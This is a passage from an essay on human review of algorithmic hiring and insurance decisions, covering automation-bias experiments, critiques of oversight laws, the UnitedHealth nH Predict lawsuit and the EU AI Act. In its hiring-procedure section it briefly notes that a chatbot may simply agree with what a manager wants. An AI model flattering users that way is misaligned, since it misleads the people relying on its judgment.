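That experiment also compared two kinds of accountability. Under outcome accountability, participants expected to be evaluated on results, such as customer satisfaction and the company's interests. Under process accountability, they expected to be evaluated on whether they had followed the company's review procedure, whatever the result.

Complacent participants were more prone than less complacent ones to accept the AI's mistake under process accountability, but not under outcome accountability. Le and Kunz think that people who answer for a procedure may mistake following its steps for thinking, and they recommend more emphasis on outcomes. However, at an average level of complacency, people were not significantly more prone to the error under one kind of accountability than the other. Outcome accountability weakened the effect of complacency,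 but the experiment does not show that it made people more accurate in general.

Other research gives a reason to value process accountability: employees who have to account for how they work tend to explore more new approaches, while those who have to account for results tend to explore fewer. Sluga, in *Hour of Judgment*, treats it as an open question which kind of accountability produces more accurate judgments. Part of the disagreement may come from what "process" means. It can mean completing a checklist, which a manager can do without much thought, or explaining how they weighed the evidence, which requires them to think.

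Ethical concerns strengthen the case for that second kind of process accountability. If the recruiting manager is judged on staff turnover, and health records predict who will leave, outcome accountability gives the manager a reason to use those records. A firm could add complaints or discrimination claims to the outcomes it counts, but few rejected applicants would know they had grounds to complain. Using the records breaches applicants' privacy during the selection process, so the firm has to examine that process to find the breach.

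### Accuracy and ethical conduct

None of the experiments above varied how actively managers evaluated an algorithm's recommendations and then counted how many unethical ones they accepted. The favouritism research concerns an ethical norm but does not involve an algorithm. The bias test in the shortlist experiment did not require people to evaluate the recommendations.

The accuracy results are still relevant, because some of the same behaviour protects both accuracy and ethical judgment. A person who opens the data page may discover a factual error or a health record. The results therefore provide more support for the first part of the claim, that evaluation can make people look, than for the rest. These experiments did not measure the judgment and motives that a manager who finds the health records would need to form a sound view and act on it.

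### Evaluating the health-records proposal

Suppose the recruiting manager has 200 applications for a customer support job, and the director wants someone who will stay for three years. The firm's software will rank the applicants. The firm also holds health information from people who asked for adjustments to their interviews. A full evaluation would start before the manager sees the ranking:

1. *What does the job require?* The manager writes down the criteria, such as handling complaints calmly and working on Saturdays. "Will stay" is a hope about the future, so the manager also notes what evidence would fairly bear on it, such as applicants' answers about their plans.
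2. *What information may the software use?* The manager asks where each kind of data came from, what the firm told applicants about it, who could lose by its use, and whether a good choice is possible without it. The manager then decides and records why: "Applicants told us about their health so that we could arrange an accessible interview. We will not use it to choose between them." Long gaps in employment need the same questions, because they can stand in for illness.
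3. *Whom would I interview?* The manager reads ten applications chosen at random and writes a provisional decision and a reason for each. It is better to keep these notes out of any chat with the software, since a chatbot that knows what the manager wants may simply agree.
4. *What would make me reject the ranking?* The manager commits to rejecting it if it draws on forbidden data, or if the vendor can't say what it draws on.

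The manager opens the ranking only after that, and first checks the list of data used to produce it. If the list includes health records, the manager rejects the whole ranking and asks for a new one, even if the top applicants look impressive. Deleting a few suspicious rejections would not be enough, because the records may have changed every applicant's rank.

If the data are acceptable, the manager compares the ranking with the ten provisional decisions. Suppose the manager wanted to interview an applicant whom the software ranked 140th. The manager may change that decision, but has to name a fact that justifies the change, such as the applicant's statement that she can't work on Saturdays. The rank doesn't count as a reason. This rule is meant to keep managers from abandoning a sound judgment after seeing the AI's, as Agudo and colleagues observed people doing.

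Finally, the manager signs the decision, knowing from the start that someone outside the department may ask about it. That person should ask about decisions that accept the algorithm's ranking as well as those that override it. If only overrides need an explanation, accepting the ranking becomes the easier choice.

The procedure combines steps that researchers have mostly tested separately and for their effect on accuracy. It is much better suited to protecting privacy than to ensuring equal treatment. To check for equal treatment, the firm would also need to count, perhaps once a year, how often applicants from different groups reach an interview.

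### What evaluation costs

The first drawback is the time required. Even a 30-second pause for each of the 200 applicants would take 100 minutes, and reading every application for three minutes would take ten hours, which might remove the reason for buying the software. The procedure above is faster because the manager settles the question of data once for each vacancy and reads only ten applications. If the question of data takes 20 minutes and each application takes three, the manager spends 50 minutes before opening the ranking. This saving depends on the software continuing to use the same data, so the manager should repeat the evaluation if the supplier or model changes.

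People may also dislike having to reflect. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes the most effective steps in earlier research as often frustrating or cumbersome, and warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment reacted more mildly. They found the systems with forcing steps more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but did not find the task more difficult or like the systems significantly less.

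The dislike was concentrated among people who enjoy demanding thought. They rated their wish to use the system at 3.44 with a forcing step and 3.75 without, while other participants showed no significant difference. But they also gained more from the step. When the AI was wrong, a forcing step helped both groups find the ingredient to remove, but only those who enjoy demanding thought became significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement. The managers who complain most about a review step may therefore be among those it helps, so an employer can't judge the step by its popularity.

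Repetition is a more serious problem, and short experiments can't measure its effects. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study spent about 15 minutes on the task, and those in Agudo and colleagues' study judged at most nine cases. Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last. In the recruiting experiment described earlier, the extra time people spent checking a less accurate algorithm seemed to shrink within a single session. A manager who writes careful justifications at first may, a few months later, be reusing the same paragraph or asking a language model to write it.

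Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the strongest forcing steps for the small share of cases where they would improve the decision most. Kunz and Le recommend rotating oversight duties and giving people fewer tasks at once. Selecting cases is harder when the fault is ethical, because software that doesn't detect a misuse of health records won't flag it for closer review. Choosing some cases at random would avoid relying on the software to detect its own faults, and managers would not know in advance which decisions they would have to explain.

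## The case against relying on human review

Critics of human review doubt that many real managers will question the data, write down their reasons and defend them to an outsider. They also think a reviewer who does none of this can be worse than no reviewer, because the reviewer makes a bad system look safe and gives everyone else someone to blame.

### What oversight rules ask of people

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents. (This is not the Green who wrote about moral deskilling.) The weakest rules restrict decisions that software makes alone, so an organisation can satisfy them by having someone click "approve". Under other rules, a person must be free to depart from the recommendation. The strictest require "meaningful" oversight, in which the reviewer can override the software,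 understands how it works and weighs all the relevant information.

Green argues that research supports none of these approaches. Letting people override an algorithm doesn't help if they override the wrong recommendations. Police in London believed that about three times as many of a facial recognition system's matches were correct as actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States made the opposite mistake, often rejecting an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial, and they tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of how the software works can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

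The evidence is mixed. Green mentions an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. But he thinks reviewers usually have a nearly impossible job, because organisations adopt software that predicts better than their staff do, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

Green's argument is strong for predictions but weaker for ethics. The recruiting manager may be worse than the software at predicting who will stay for three years, but can still see that applicants gave their health records for another purpose. When the fault is hidden, as when the software treats a gap in employment as a sign of illness, the argument applies almost in full.

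### A false sense of security, and someone to blame

Green also argues that having a human reviewer makes it easier to adopt software that nobody should be using. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. It upheld one man's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if the score isn't allowed to change any sentences, there is no reason to use it, and if it does change them, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

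Organisations can also describe the same software in two ways. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected. Similarly, a recruitment firm could tell its clients that the ranking beats human recruiters, but tell rejected applicants that a human made the decision.

When something goes wrong, the reviewer is the easiest person to blame. Madeleine Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who protects a technology by taking the blame, despite having had little control over it.

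One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. The blame seemed fair because the operators did make mistakes. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which misled them. Plant managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the trouble began.

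The recruiting manager could be in the same position after approving a list of names without being able to see that it was based on health records. Elish studied a few famous accidents, so her work shows how the wrong person can be blamed but not how often this happens. The bank studies described earlier suggest that it could be common, since participants held a person more responsible for an unexplained error when that person's partner was an AI. Human review, which the Poznań researchers see as a protection for applicants, may therefore expose managers to unfair blame.

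### HR and banking professionals with a biased AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an unusually large test of human oversight with professionals, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The job and loan applicants were 528 people in Italy and Germany, who added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers then trained models to predict how well each applicant had done. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

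Next, 1,411 HR and banking professionals from the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. HR professionals earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower had repaid more.

The researchers told participants given the generic AI that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They also showed them how much weight it gave each characteristic. Complacency research tests whether people notice a fault, but these participants had been told about it.

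The warning didn't protect applicants. Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, they favoured men over women and discriminated against Italians.

The European professionals often departed from the AI's advice, however. Even when it gave one applicant a clearly better overall grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. In the shortlist experiment by Wilson and colleagues, by contrast, people mostly copied the AI's bias. The European professionals overrode the advice partly to suit their own preferences for a certain gender or nationality, which influenced their choices as much with either AI as without one. Their decisions reflected some of the AI's discrimination as well as their own, so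 frequent overrides don't show that review is working.

Money may partly explain this, since most participants would have earned significantly more by always following whichever AI they were given. The generic AI was also more accurate than the other, at about 91% against 85% in the hiring task, though the researchers did not check this on a separate set of applicants. Gender and nationality helped predict performance.

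Thirteen of the professionals later took part in interviews and workshops. They saw their role as representing their employer's point of view and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they seldom learned how their decisions had turned out. Thirteen volunteers can't represent a whole profession, but their answers suggest that the problem lay in what they intended to do, so paying closer attention would not fix it.

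### When review adds more errors than it removes

An honest and attentive reviewer can also do harm by rejecting good recommendations. Suppose software makes 100 recommendations and 10 are unethical. The manager catches 40% of those 10 and wrongly overturns 5% of the other 90. That leaves 6 unethical recommendations in place and adds about 4.5 new errors, for a total of about 10.5 errors, compared with 10 without the manager.

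Whether review is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of error is. It pays if

p × c × H > (1 − p) × w × E + T,

where p is the share of recommendations that are unethical, c is the share of those that the manager catches, and H is the harm one of them would do. On the other side, w is the share of sound recommendations that the manager wrongly overturns, E is the harm of overturning one, and T is the cost of the manager's time per recommendation.

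If both errors are equally harmful and review time is ignored, review in the example reduces harm only if the manager catches more than 45% of the unethical recommendations or wrongly overturns fewer than 4.4% of the sound ones. The table shows how the results for the 100 recommendations differ when one assumption changes. Its last column also ignores review time.

| What changes | Unethical decisions prevented | New errors | Review pays if an unethical decision is worse than a new error by a factor of |
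|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| The manager catches 80% | 8 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| The manager wrongly overturns only 1% | 4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Only 1 recommendation in 100 is unethical | 0.4 | 5 | 12 |

The raw count of errors in the first row overstates the case against review. Misusing someone's medical history is surely more than 1.1 times as bad as interviewing the second-best applicant, so review would be worthwhile if it were quick. But at three minutes per recommendation, the manager would spend five hours preventing four unethical decisions.

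The last row of the table is more troubling. As the software improves, a reviewer has fewer faulty recommendations to catch, but the number of sound ones they could wrongly reject hardly changes. The table also assumes that managers stay equally alert when faults are rare, which the research on complacency makes unlikely.

The calculation assumes that wrongly overturned recommendations are spread randomly across applicants and that the manager replaces each unethical recommendation with an ethical decision. If most of the 4.5 new errors hurt applicants of one nationality, they are also breaches of equal treatment, and the case for review is much weaker. A colleague could reread the eight or nine overturned recommendations with little effort and correct many of the new errors, but would not see the six unethical recommendations that the manager approved.

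### What organisations reward

How many faults a reviewer stops also depends on how people who object are treated. Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam ran a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers could follow an AI's recommendation or use their own judgment, and managers then set their bonuses. The researchers' announcement on ResponseSource and Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025) both report that managers paid less to people who departed from the AI, even when the person's own judgment had produced the better decision.

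If managers treat their staff like this at work, a reviewer who rejects a recommendation risks losing money even after being proved right. The announcement omits the number of participants and the size of the cuts, and its claim that "many organisations" rely too much on AI goes well beyond what a laboratory experiment can show.

Another experiment found pressure in the opposite direction. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers through Upwork to sort images with an AI's help. An HR evaluator's ratings would help decide who received a second job at double the pay. Some workers knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew the evaluator would also see how often they had changed their answer to match the AI's.

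Workers switched to the AI's answer 30.5% of the time when this was private and 26.2% of the time when the evaluator could see it. Their accuracy was also lower when the evaluator could see them switch, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. They all knew the evaluator had instructions to judge only how accurate they would be in the same AI-assisted task, so they had no official reason to avoid the AI's answers. They seem to have feared looking unsure of their own judgment.

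The fear of being judged for using AI was realistic. When Almog later asked rehired workers to rate each other, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer, although their own pay depended on choosing an accurate colleague. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) also reports a companion experiment with 220 people, in which use of the AI fell by 4.5 percentage points when participants expected a researcher to review it on a short video call, even though the review had no effect on their pay.

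The two lines of research don't contradict each other, because they differ in what the observer saw and what was at stake. One firm may punish people for ignoring expensive software, while another looks down on people who rely on it. *Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025) offers some support for this. Participants imagined being new consultants whose report had disappointed a client, and they reported more regret if they had gone against the office's custom on whether to ask an AI tool or a senior analyst.

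None of these experiments involved an ethical problem, but both pressures could hurt applicants. A recruiting manager who expects trouble for overriding the algorithm will let more unethical recommendations through, while one who wants to look independent may overturn sound recommendations.

### Targets and rapid denials in health insurance

Lawsuits against American health insurers describe this problem at a much larger scale. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with about six million others. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, cites internal documents reported by the health news outlet STAT. According to these documents, staff had a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the algorithm's prediction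 and risked discipline if they missed it.

If that target applied to each patient, a reviewer could have changed a 20-day prediction by only about five hours. Even if it applied to an average, a reviewer who gave one patient an extra week would have had to shorten other patients' stays to make up for it. Staff would still have reviewed the predictions, but with very little room to use their judgment.

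Potter is a critic of the industry, and the central claims remain allegations. The *Plaintiffs’ Class Action Complaint* (2023) accuses UnitedHealth of using AI "in place of real medical professionals" to wrongly deny care to elderly patients. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle. The insurer stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for care for nearly a year, until he died. A spokesperson for Optum, another part of UnitedHealth, told Becker’s that the tool does not make coverage decisions (*Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

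According to the complaint, patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. This success rate is widely repeated as the algorithm's "90% error rate", but it can't be applied to all denials because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. Potter also reports that more than 80% of appeals succeeded across the private Medicare plans in 2023, so a high success rate isn't unique to this algorithm.

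The court has not decided whether the allegations are true. It dismissed several claims but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts with patients (Midpage, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, 2025). In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over extensive records on its use of AI in handling claims (ArentFox Schiff, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*). In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026).

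The plaintiffs' contract claim is that the company broke a promise of human judgment. According to Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, the plan's documents said clinicians would make the coverage decisions, and the court allowed the search of company records because of this claim. A firm that reassures people with a human reviewer may therefore have to prove in court that the reviewer did something.

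Cigna faces a separate lawsuit over a system called PxDx, and Potter reported in September 2026 that the company was still fighting it. The complaint alleges that PxDx let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is true, a doctor approved each denial but had no time to read the patient's medical file.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is meant to prevent this kind of empty review. It treats software that screens or evaluates job applicants as high-risk. Article 14 mainly requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output.

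Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A recruiter who has never seen what data the software uses, or who can't reject a ranking without the director's permission, would fit this description badly. The Act takes effect in stages, so employers have to check the current timetable for their kind of system.

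These duties require more than having someone click "approve". But neither article sets a minimum share of faults that reviewers must catch or a minimum time per decision. Neither expressly forbids a bonus scheme that penalizes reviewers for overriding recommendations, although such a scheme would be hard to reconcile with giving them real authority.

### Do these failures count against active evaluation?

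Supporters of active evaluation can reply that most of these examples involve review in name only. A doctor with one second per claim has no time to form a view. Employees have no real authority if they face discipline for departing from a prediction, and no protection if they lose a bonus for being right. Such cases aren't fair evidence that people can't review recommendations well when their employer wants them to.

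The Joint Research Centre's experiment is harder to dismiss because its participants were professionals who knew about the bias and could choose whomever they liked. However, they didn't have to state their own judgment first or give reasons, and their pay rewarded only performance. The experiment shows that knowing about the bias and being free to choose aren't enough to prevent discrimination. It leaves open whether having to justify each choice, or pay that didn't reward discrimination, would have changed the result.

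There is some evidence that better conditions improve human review. Green accepts that asking people to decide before they see the software's advice can improve decisions. Almog cites a study by Grimon and Mills in which child protection workers benefited from an algorithm. Their managers encouraged them to discuss its advice in team meetings, and they were trained on what information they had that the algorithm lacked. The algorithm used only the family's background, while the workers also had the details of the call reporting a concern. A recruiting manager could have a similarly specific task, such as checking where the data came from, instead of a general instruction to "review the list".

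But this evidence is about the quality of decisions, and nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers with time, authority and protection stop more unethical recommendations. The reply explains well why reviewers have failed in the past, but it gives much less reason to expect them to succeed in future, especially if they are managers who put their company's interests before their own sense of fairness.

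If supporters call every failed review "nominal", no result could count against active evaluation. Green similarly criticizes the policies he surveyed because none of them defines "meaningful" oversight. Supporters should say in advance what they would accept as a fair test. For example, they could require that reviewers have at least three minutes per case, can see the data, lose nothing by objecting, and catch at least 80% of planted faults.

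Green also raises an objection that applies even when reviewers are good. If ranking applicants by their predicted illnesses is wrong in itself, a reviewer who corrects the ranking's mistakes makes the practice look more respectable. The conscientious manager described earlier would respond better, by rejecting the whole ranking, but this would protect only the applicants for one vacancy. Other departments may go on using the same software.

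### Dealing with the system first

Green would shift most of the scrutiny to before a government agency uses an algorithm. The agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, and show by experiment that people can oversee it and make better decisions with its help. The public would then review the explanation and evidence, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police.

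For everything else, Green asks how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the software has proved in tests. Software that has passed rigorous tests could handle decisions that need little judgment. People should decide alone if a decision needs a lot of judgment and the software is unreliable. In cases between these two, people would decide by default and use the software only if research showed that it helped. Recruitment needs a good deal of judgment, so under this approach an employer would have to show that its managers choose better with the ranking than without it.

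A private firm's purchases don't need public approval, but the firm could give a works council or an outside auditor the power to reject them. Before launching the software, it could also plant faults to test both the software and its managers. Committees can fail too. For example, a committee that has already spent the budget on the software has a reason to approve it.

Blocking an unethical option is often more reliable than asking someone to notice it. Suppose six of the ten unethical recommendations in the earlier example used health records. If the firm cuts off the software's access to those records, and acceptable recommendations replace the six, it prevents all six breaches without anyone having to spot them.

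The fair AI in the Joint Research Centre's experiment shows both the value and the limits of this approach. The researchers made it fair by leaving out gender and nationality, after a more sophisticated method had struggled to protect both at once. It removed the gender bias from the professionals' choices but not the nationality bias, because they could still see applicants' nationalities. Hiding nationality from the professionals too might have reduced that bias, though proxies could still let bias in.

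Gaudeul and colleagues therefore recommend checking outcomes regularly, reviewing people's overrides for bias, and giving them clearer rules on when to override. The yearly count of interviews suggested earlier would be one such check.

Once the firm has blocked the health records, four recommendations in 100 are unethical. The same manager would catch 1.6 of them and wrongly overturn 4.8 sound ones, so checking every recommendation is worthwhile only if an unethical decision is at least three times as bad as a wrongly overturned recommendation. The manager's time would probably do more good on a random sample, unusual cases and complaints from applicants. Complaints alone would miss many unethical decisions. Only about 12% of the denials by private Medicare plans in 2023 led to an appeal, even though the patients knew what the insurer had refused them.
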